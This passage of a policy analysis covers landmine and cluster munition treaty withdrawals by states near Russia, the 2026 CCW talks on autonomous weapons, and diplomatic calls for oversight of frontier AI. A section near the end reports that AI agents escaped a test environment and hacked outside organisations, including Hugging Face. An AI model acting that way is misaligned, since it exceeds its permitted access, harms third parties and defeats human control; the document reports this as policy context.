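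The landmine treaty fits much less well, because many of its members owned mines and some had sold them, including Italy, once one of the world's largest exporters. Between October 1995 and December 1997, the governments willing to ban mines went from a small minority to 122. Mines had not become less useful in that time, so military value cannot explain the change. Elections explain part of it, since Britain and France both moved towards a ban in 1997 after new governments took office. But the new ministers had a draft treaty and a deadline in front of them because of the campaign.

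Britain's decision on cluster munitions is even harder to dismiss. British forces had used the weapons in Iraq in 2003, and the defence ministry wanted to keep some of them. During the Dublin conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled the ministry and gave up the whole stock.

When the campaign against landmines began, the end of the Cold War had already made mines less valuable to most of Europe, where armies had planned to use them against a Soviet invasion. This made the campaign's demand for a ban easier to accept. When negotiators in Dublin agreed to ban cluster munitions, they exempted certain advanced weapons that carry fewer than ten smaller bombs, each able to find a single target and to destroy itself if it misses. Several European armies owned such weapons or planned to buy them, so the ban let them keep the most modern weapons of this kind.

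Military value seems to explain fairly well which states refuse to join a treaty, while campaigns better explain when the other states join and how strict the treaty is. In the ten-state example, a campaign can bring in the states that value the weapon at 2 to 6, which would otherwise have kept it, but not those that value it at 12 or 15. So a member may also leave if the weapon becomes more valuable to it.

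### Withdrawals by states near Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made mines and cluster munitions more valuable to Russia's neighbours. Five of them have since left one or both treaties.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
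| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five gave much the same reason, that the invasion had fundamentally changed their security, according to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). RBC (2026) quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying that his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty. He promised that Finland would not use mines in peacetime. Lithuania had made a similar case for leaving the cluster munitions convention, although it had never owned the weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that convention.

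These states are preparing to acquire landmines now that they are leaving the treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. It now plans to make a million new ones, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026). Lithuania expects to spend hundreds of millions of euros to buy and produce mines, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026).

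The campaign's methods worked poorly against governments that feared invasion. At least 22 member states, more than 100 Nobel laureates and 80,000 petitioners objected to the withdrawals (Human Rights Watch, 2025), but none of the five withdrawing states reconsidered. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, objected that these treaties exist to govern conduct in war. He argued that a state undermines the whole body of law if it keeps them in peacetime and leaves when it feels threatened.

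The landmine treaty's exit clause may have led the five states to leave sooner. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. The drafters meant to prevent a government from dropping the ban just when it mattered. But the clause gives a country that thinks war is possible a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

Ukraine waited until it was at war before announcing, in July 2025, that it was suspending the convention banning anti-personnel mines. Its foreign ministry argued that the ban limits the country's right to defend itself and that there had been no Russian aggression when Ukraine joined, according to *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (2026). The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

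After Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention, campaigners warned of a domino effect in the press release for Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), saying that Lithuania's decision had already affected the landmine treaty. The ten-state example shows how that could happen. If a war raises the weapon's value from 2 to 10 for the first state that followed the core, that state leaves. The state that values the weapon at 6 is then left with only six other members and has no clear reason to stay. If it leaves too, the others follow one by one until only the core of three remains.

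The landmine treaty has not collapsed through a chain of withdrawals. By December 2026 the only states to have left were five that border Russia, and their shared fear of it can explain their exits without one having prompted the next. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. This may be partly because its border is short and remote, but Norway also led the cluster munitions talks and hosted the final landmine negotiations, so it has more of its reputation invested in the bans. Most other members destroyed their mines long ago and have no hostile neighbour, so leaving would gain them little.

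The treaty has lost more than its membership count shows. Tonga and the Marshall Islands, which has no army, joined in 2025. Similarly, the cluster munitions convention gained Vanuatu in 2025 after losing Lithuania. Timor-Leste declared at the convention's review conference in September 2026 that it intends to join, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*.

### The price of leaving out the major powers

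The landmine negotiators refused the American requests in Oslo and got a ban without exceptions. Campaigners can monitor such a ban easily, because any use by a member is a violation. An exception for Korea might have brought in the United States, but other states with hostile neighbours would have asked for exceptions too, and the Senate might still have refused to ratify. Because the United States stayed out, its restraint remained a matter of policy, which Hegseth could reverse with a memo. As a member, it would have had to give notice and wait six months before withdrawing, as Finland did.

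The cluster munitions negotiators made more concessions. They exempted advanced weapons. They also let members fight alongside allies that still use banned ones, and this made it easier for NATO countries to join. Members have gained considerably, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) records that 18 of them have finished clearing their land. But most of the harm now occurs in countries outside the treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is a member.

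The Convention on Cluster Munitions made it harder to agree on limits that the large users would accept. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, backed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. American officials said it would cover more than two million of their own weapons. About fifty governments, most of them members of the stricter convention, objected that the protocol would legitimise newer types. Because the CCW works by consensus, their objection blocked it. They may have been right that a weak protocol would have damaged the stigma against cluster munitions. But to protect the existing ban, they gave up a binding limit on some of the world's largest stockpiles, which belonged to states that had not joined it.

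No such offer was available for nuclear weapons, so the negotiators gave up little by going ahead. They produced the first treaty to ban the weapons completely, with duties to help victims and clean up test sites. At the 2026 conference, the members agreed on a UN-run programme to match affected communities with offers of help, but they postponed a trust fund to pay for it. The treaty lacks a detailed procedure for verifying that a nuclear-armed state has disarmed, the problem over which the 1946 talks failed. The negotiators left verification to an international authority that members would choose later, and none of the states that would have to admit its inspectors helped write the treaty.

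## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have pursued it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They have stayed there, although supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions left when the CCW's consensus rule blocked them. Most governments say they favour a treaty on autonomous weapons, so these talks are the closest available test of whether wide support produces binding rules on an AI technology. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed only to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding.

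### From informal meetings to an agreed text

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched its campaign in April 2013. That November, CCW members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts.

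The group agreed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but disagreed on whether states need new law. *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (Trumbull, 2024) describes both positions. A minority of states think the existing rules are enough, because armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. They add that more precise weapons could spare civilians. The majority reply that commanders cannot make these judgements if they cannot predict what a weapon will attack, and that an algorithm should not decide who dies.

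Most of the group wanted a duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the weapons. The United States and a few others objected that the phrase is vague and that human control is only one way to obey the law. Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, points out that the law of war already contains vague standards, such as "all feasible precautions", and that vagueness leaves armies some discretion.

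In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft without settling whether the result would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

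The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. RBC reports that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The number of participants in the consensus therefore overstates the demand for limits.

### What 163 votes were for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in July 2023 that states conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined his appeal that October. In a 2024 report, Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot be used lawfully, and for rules on all others. The ban would add little, because using those weapons is already illegal. How much the treaty would require states to change would depend mostly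 on the rules for the other weapons.

Austria put forward the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Human Rights Watch welcomed it as a way to involve every UN member and to discuss ethics, proliferation and international security as well as the law of war. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Later resolutions passed by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025, when the United States switched its vote from yes to no.

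The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* both report that 163 states supported the October 2026 resolution. Support has been high since the first vote and has hardly changed. However, the ICRC describes the latest resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which could be voluntary, so some of the 163 states may not want a treaty.

Governments took other positions in 2026 that committed them to more.

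| Position taken in 2026 | States | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the First Committee resolution | 163 | 84% of 193 UN members |
| Favoured binding rules at the CCW conference | About 100 | 78% of 128 CCW parties |
| Accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations | More than 70 | 55% of CCW parties |
| Supported a one-year deadline for a treaty | About a dozen | 9% of CCW parties |

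(The last three shares assume that all the states counted are CCW parties.)

The fall from 163 to about 100 mostly reflects the CCW's smaller membership. Support for a short deadline was much weaker, though a state could want a treaty and still think a year was too little time to write one.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

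*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He writes that early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that a series of concessions followed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
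| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
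| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Under the final mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that a binding protocol is one of the options. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

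The change from "consider and formulate elements" in 2023 to "elaborate an instrument" in 2026 is progress, since the group now has to produce a whole text. But any party can still block that text, or its adoption as a protocol.

### Who blocked a binding mandate

The Guardian stressed Russia's role. According to its report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats said the Russians were filibustering in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press, named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach. In the Associated Press account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger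 language but attributed that week's obstruction largely to Russia.

The accounts are compatible, because obstructing the meeting is different from opposing a binding treaty. According to Løvold's chronology, the majority tried to satisfy both Russia and the United States by giving up a commitment to a binding protocol before 2:00 on Saturday. Russia then reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". If this is right, Russia was responsible for the weakest parts of the final wording, but its last objections were not why the conference ended without a treaty mandate. The United States had also proposed taking five years to settle a mandate, according to the Guardian.

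Most of this evidence comes from unnamed diplomats and supporters of a treaty. Delegates also told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. The claim could have been true or a bargaining tactic.

The consensus rule makes it harder to know what the other sceptical states would have done. Once one government is sure to object, the rest can avoid the blame for a veto and express support they will not have to act on.

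### Positions and interests

The governments most firmly against binding rules have advanced autonomous weapons programmes. The United States, Russia and Israel would have to restrict weapons they are developing, while most other states would give up much less. The United States is also reluctant to support voluntary texts, and refused to endorse the 2026 military AI declaration. It told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it was still unwilling to commit to a treaty.

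The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, but it listed European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or would accept one. In a 2025 working paper, France and Germany had joined other states in declaring themselves ready to negotiate from the experts' text (United Nations, 2025). Presumably some governments preferred a non-binding agreement but would not have vetoed a protocol.

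China was willing too, the Guardian reported, but its own papers suggest that it wants a narrow ban. In 2018 it told the expert group that a lethal autonomous weapon has five basic characteristics, including that nobody can stop it once it has started, that it kills indiscriminately and that it can learn to exceed what people expect of it. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons of roughly this kind while allowing "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. A treaty on those terms would probably require little change in China's plans, because an army has little use for a weapon it cannot stop.

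Autonomy can help Ukraine fight a larger army because one operator can manage several drones, and a drone that finds its own target can keep attacking after jamming cuts its radio link. Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. By November 2026 the Guardian counted Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine could gain from a limit that Russia also obeyed, but it could also express willingness at little risk while Russia was blocking the talks.

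Fear of Russia doesn't fully determine a government's position. Norway joined the 2025 paper, and so did Finland, which was leaving the landmine treaty at the time.

Many of the strongest supporters do not lead in these weapons or expect to face them soon. Panama, one of the seven proposers, has no army. These states would give up little, but they have an interest in stopping the weapons from spreading. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told a forum in September that the technology was becoming more accessible and that its effects would reach well beyond a few advanced states. He also wanted assurance that restraint would not harm a state's legitimate security interests (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

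Military strength alone is a poor guide to a state's position. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, yet it was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013, and it joined the 2025 paper. Its main rival, India, voted against the first General Assembly resolution and abstained on the second. Pakistan probably expects India to gain more from an unrestricted race, so, like the follower in the earlier example, it prefers equal limits to racing.

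### Why the landmine strategy transfers badly

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the Stop Killer Robots campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argued that the campaign had modelled its strategy on these earlier successes and was unlikely to succeed with it, because autonomous weapons pose a different kind of problem: they have few visible victims, autonomy is a function rather than an object, and armies expect it to be very valuable.

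Landmine campaigners could show governments thousands of amputees. The ICRC now says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons are "already a reality" and spreading fast. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts, though armies have not yet deployed them widely. But wider use may not make the victims easier to identify, because a drone causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the target, and often only the army that launched it knows which did. Campaigners therefore lack both the images that created demand for the landmine ban and the easy detection of violations that helps sustain it.

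A mine is also much easier to define than an autonomous weapon. Trumbull explains that a weapon can be autonomous to different degrees and in different tasks, such as navigation or identifying targets. A broad definition would cover some missile defences already in service. France has used a definition so narrow that it includes only systems able to change their own rules of operation.

Campaigners reply that a treaty can regulate how armies use autonomy without listing every weapon that has it. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This largely avoids having to list weapons, but it makes violations harder to detect. Two identical drones can run different software, and an update can remove the step at which an operator approves a strike. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the technology is widely used and its lawful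 and banned versions are hard to tell apart. That combination produced almost no arms control agreements. Trumbull adds that military secrecy would make it difficult for a state to prove that its weapon complied.

The high military value of autonomous weapons is the hardest difference for campaigners to overcome. The Red Cross could argue that mines had been of limited use, but weapons that process information and react faster than people may give an army a large advantage. Campaigners can answer that the advantage will not last once rivals and armed groups have the same weapons. That concern helped persuade the United States to accept the ban on blinding lasers, although the Pentagon had less to give up in that case.

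In a 2019 article, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to base their case on human dignity. Better sensors might one day overcome the objection that machines cannot recognise civilians, but the objection that machines should not decide to kill would remain. Nakamitsu and the ICRC now make the dignity argument prominently. The argument has probably helped keep the General Assembly majority together, but the leading developers still refuse to accept binding rules.

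### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked for a mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol and noted that states had another procedural option if they could not reach consensus. Supporters can now work within the new mandate until 2028, seek a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly, or start a separate process like the one that produced the landmine treaty.

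The main argument for negotiating in the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India are all parties. A protocol they accepted could restrain far more weapons than a treaty without them. Trumbull also warns that a strict treaty negotiated elsewhere might end the expert group's discussions and make the armies of states that don't join less open about their weapons.

Critics answer that the forum cannot produce binding rules. The Guardian reported that the forum had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is nearly right, though the parties adopted a protocol on clearing explosive remnants in 2003. The new mandate still requires consensus, so Russia or the United States could block an agreement however long supporters wait. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to negotiate elsewhere.

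The 163 votes of 2026 would easily exceed a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. States outside the CCW could also take part there. Several had been shut out of the Geneva negotiations, and Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair in protest on the last day. A stand-alone process could move faster still, since its hosts could invite only governments willing to negotiate a ban. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

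Supporters would be choosing between a weak protocol that every state accepted and a strict treaty with fewer members. Suppose the protocol would prevent 10% of all harmful uses of autonomous weapons, and the treaty would prevent 80% of its members' harmful uses. The treaty would prevent more only if its members accounted for more than 12.5% of all harmful uses. If they accounted for 5%, it would prevent 4% of the total. It could do more over time if it deterred future buyers or attached a stigma to the weapons, as the landmine treaty partly did.

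Starting talks elsewhere might also change the bargaining in Geneva. Trumbull thinks a strict treaty would harm the United States even if it stayed out, for example by damaging its reputation and making it harder to fight alongside allies that had joined. He therefore advises Washington to help write a more limited one. But Russia has fewer allies likely to join and seems to care less about being criticized for staying out, and it can block a CCW protocol on its own.

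Supporters could have left the CCW at any time since 2013. Their decision to stay suggests that many either see little value in a treaty without the main developers or do not want to confront those states. The first reason is a sensible judgement, but the second means that they want a treaty less than their votes suggest. If the expert group again fails to agree on binding rules by 2028, the number of governments that join a process elsewhere will be better evidence of how much they want a treaty.

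## Who is asking for a treaty on frontier AI and who is refusing

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal for oversight of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

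The Call does not mention a treaty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Some reports made it sound stronger. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as urging binding safety measures. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* wrote that the institution would set binding standards, but the Call says only "set standards". The leaders want mandatory testing but do not say whether national laws or a treaty would require it.

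Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the AI oversight body that Norway and Finland have proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests that he has a binding agreement in mind, because that agency rests on a statute its members ratified. But governments could also create the body by a UN resolution, in which case it would have no power to make binding rules, like the UN Forum on Forests.

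### Who signed the Call

The Finnish list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports 21 countries and the Commission a day later. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, counts 22 countries in the institute's *Statement*. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list.

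The companies with the most capable models are American or Chinese, so the signatories were mostly asking for rules on other countries' developers. The earlier cases counted a state as demanding a treaty only if it accepted limits on itself, and by that standard the Call is weak evidence of demand. The signatories would still give up something, because several have AI companies of their own and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. They also want oversight that doesn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI, so they are asking for a share of the benefits as well as protection from the risks.

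Singapore went further than the joint text. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A few days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards" (The Irish Times). He compared this to the UN's approach to climate change, so Singapore's proposal could lead to a treaty that, like the 1992 climate convention, imposes few obligations at first.

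The table shows what the main governments had asked for or accepted by December 2026.

| Government | What it supports | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Call | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible UN institution | Institution, with no mention of a treaty |
| Singapore | The same, with a UN framework convention as an option | Possibly a treaty |
| France | An international AI organisation and common evaluation standards | Institution and voluntary commitments |
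| China | A global framework agreed by consensus, with a role for the UN | Unspecified |
| Britain | Cooperation on testing and governance | Talks |
| United States | A dialogue and an incident channel with China | Talks |

The only binding AI treaty so far, the Council of Europe's convention, still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force.

### France, Britain and India

France wants international rules partly to gain access to frontier models, so a treaty that only limited what companies may build would not satisfy it. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply. At the G7 summit a few days later, President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist" and urged the United States to share its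 best models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He has since asked for an international AI organisation, arguing that it would keep those models from ending up in the hands of a few, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Agence France-Presse.

On 9 November Macron held a meeting, mostly by video, that produced a voluntary declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to sharing information and building early-warning systems. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten companies. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and a French group, the Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), objected that it is too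 weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

All the signatory states except France had also signed the September appeal. Macron had brought together only a small group of leaders, so the drop from 20 countries to six doesn't show that support had fallen. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the meeting, but their countries did not sign, according to the German news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*.

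Britain still seems willing to cooperate on AI. British and Norwegian ministers met three days after the Paris meeting. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records their intention to exchange knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks, and to make international rules on AI more compatible. In February 2025 Britain had refused to sign the declaration of an earlier AI summit in Paris, saying it gave too little practical clarity about global governance. The same preference for technical work over general statements may explain its absence in 2026.

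India's absence is harder to explain. It co-chaired the 2025 summit and supported the declaration that Britain rejected, so it doesn't object to every joint text on AI. It has often resisted treaties that might lock it into an unequal position, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It may see testing rules and capability thresholds the same way, but that is speculation.

Poorer countries do not share a single position. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses with Goldberg how governments may agree that AI is risky but differ sharply over what the risks are, particularly between developed and developing countries. A treaty that addressed only loss of control over frontier models might therefore offer many governments little of what they want.

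### The American refusal

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, Trump gave a different reason for refusing closer cooperation with China: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." He added that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to the other side. The Irish Times reported all three statements.

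If the United States is refusing a treaty because it is ahead, it might reconsider once its lead shrinks. But if it objects to any international authority over American companies, it would keep refusing even after falling behind. Trump and his officials have given both reasons, so it is unclear from their statements alone what they would do if China caught up.

Trump sounded more cautious about AI in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. He still opposed international regulation. An American government can believe that AI needs oversight and still prefer to act alone, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

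### What China supports

At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He wanted states to coordinate their development strategies, governance and technical standards. He also criticised American efforts to build supply chains that depend less on China, and said every country should be free to choose its AI products.

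This is more support for international governance than the United States has offered, but it isn't a request for a treaty limiting frontier AI. Coordinated standards don't have to slow development, and a framework that works by consensus would give China a veto. In July 2025 China had proposed its own global AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. It may have stayed out of the Finnish and Norwegian initiative because it wants a larger part in designing any institution.

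China also takes little risk by supporting a global framework while the United States opposes one. In the autonomous weapons talks, Russia's objections may similarly have spared other sceptics from having to object themselves. An offer to let foreign evaluators test Chinese models would be much better evidence of what Beijing is willing to accept.

### The US–China dialogue

Fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda before the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on it, but they agreed to set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or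 what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November, but it is not clear whether it has. Trump and Xi met again that month around the Shenzhen summit, but their meeting may not have been a session of the dialogue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed at the Shenzhen talks that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The public account of it therefore comes from one side, and Bessent's wording leaves open whether a person must approve each strike or only supervise the system that selects targets. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, agreed with the principle but warned that without clear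 limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what a machine recommends.

An earlier understanding between Xi and President Biden was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Neither understanding is a treaty, but a written statement makes it harder for either side to deny later what it accepted.

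Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made both more willing to reach agreements, so the sequence doesn't show that a hotline leads to a treaty. The AI channel shows that each government using it wants to know about some of the other's accidents, which is useful to both even if they continue to race.

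### How the 2026 incidents entered the argument

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. The September Call refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". On the day the Call appeared, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre, who links the warning to the Hugging Face attack.

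Warnings from inside the companies may have mattered as much as the attacks, which probably made the warnings easier to believe. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10%. A few days later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk. Støre told Norwegian media that he had launched the initiative in response to concerns from company representatives. He said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

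Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress on global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The incidents have not had that effect so far. Governments have agreed most readily to steps that demand little of the leading states, as they did after the nuclear accidents. About two months after the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The September and November declarations both called for better sharing of warnings, but none of these steps requires a company to stop building anything.

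Two conditions that helped governments act quickly after Chernobyl were also missing. The AI breaches affected computer systems rather than people's health, and governments had no draft treaty on AI incidents ready in July 2026. Despite concern about AI escaping human control, the CCW talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a binding mandate, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Red lines, superintelligence and public opinion

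Campaigners have asked for a treaty much more plainly than governments have. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits AI must never cross. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, the call differed from earlier letters in seeking binding international rules instead of a pause or voluntary pledges. Signatories included AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

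The campaign wanted any agreement to include a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it, according to Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*. It offered examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. This let people with different fears sign the same letter, but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* described the United States and China as unlikely to adopt red lines. By December 2026, weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not begun negotiating such an agreement.

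In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not specify whether governments should impose the ban through a treaty or through national laws. That makes it easier to sign than a treaty proposal, because signatories do not have to say what their country should do if others refuse.

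Some critics of the companies want national action first. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, told cash.ch that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the European Union and the United States could hold companies responsible now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking. Aguirre asks every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm, halt work on AI that improves itself and keep companies that don't comply out of its market. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a superintelligence ban that "can't wait until 2027".

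National laws would take effect faster than a treaty, and a large market such as the European Union could influence companies based elsewhere. A country can ban a dangerous model from its own market, but it can't stop another country from training it. If an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere, such a ban gives limited protection. National laws could therefore replace a treaty for risks from using a product, but much less so for risks from developing it.

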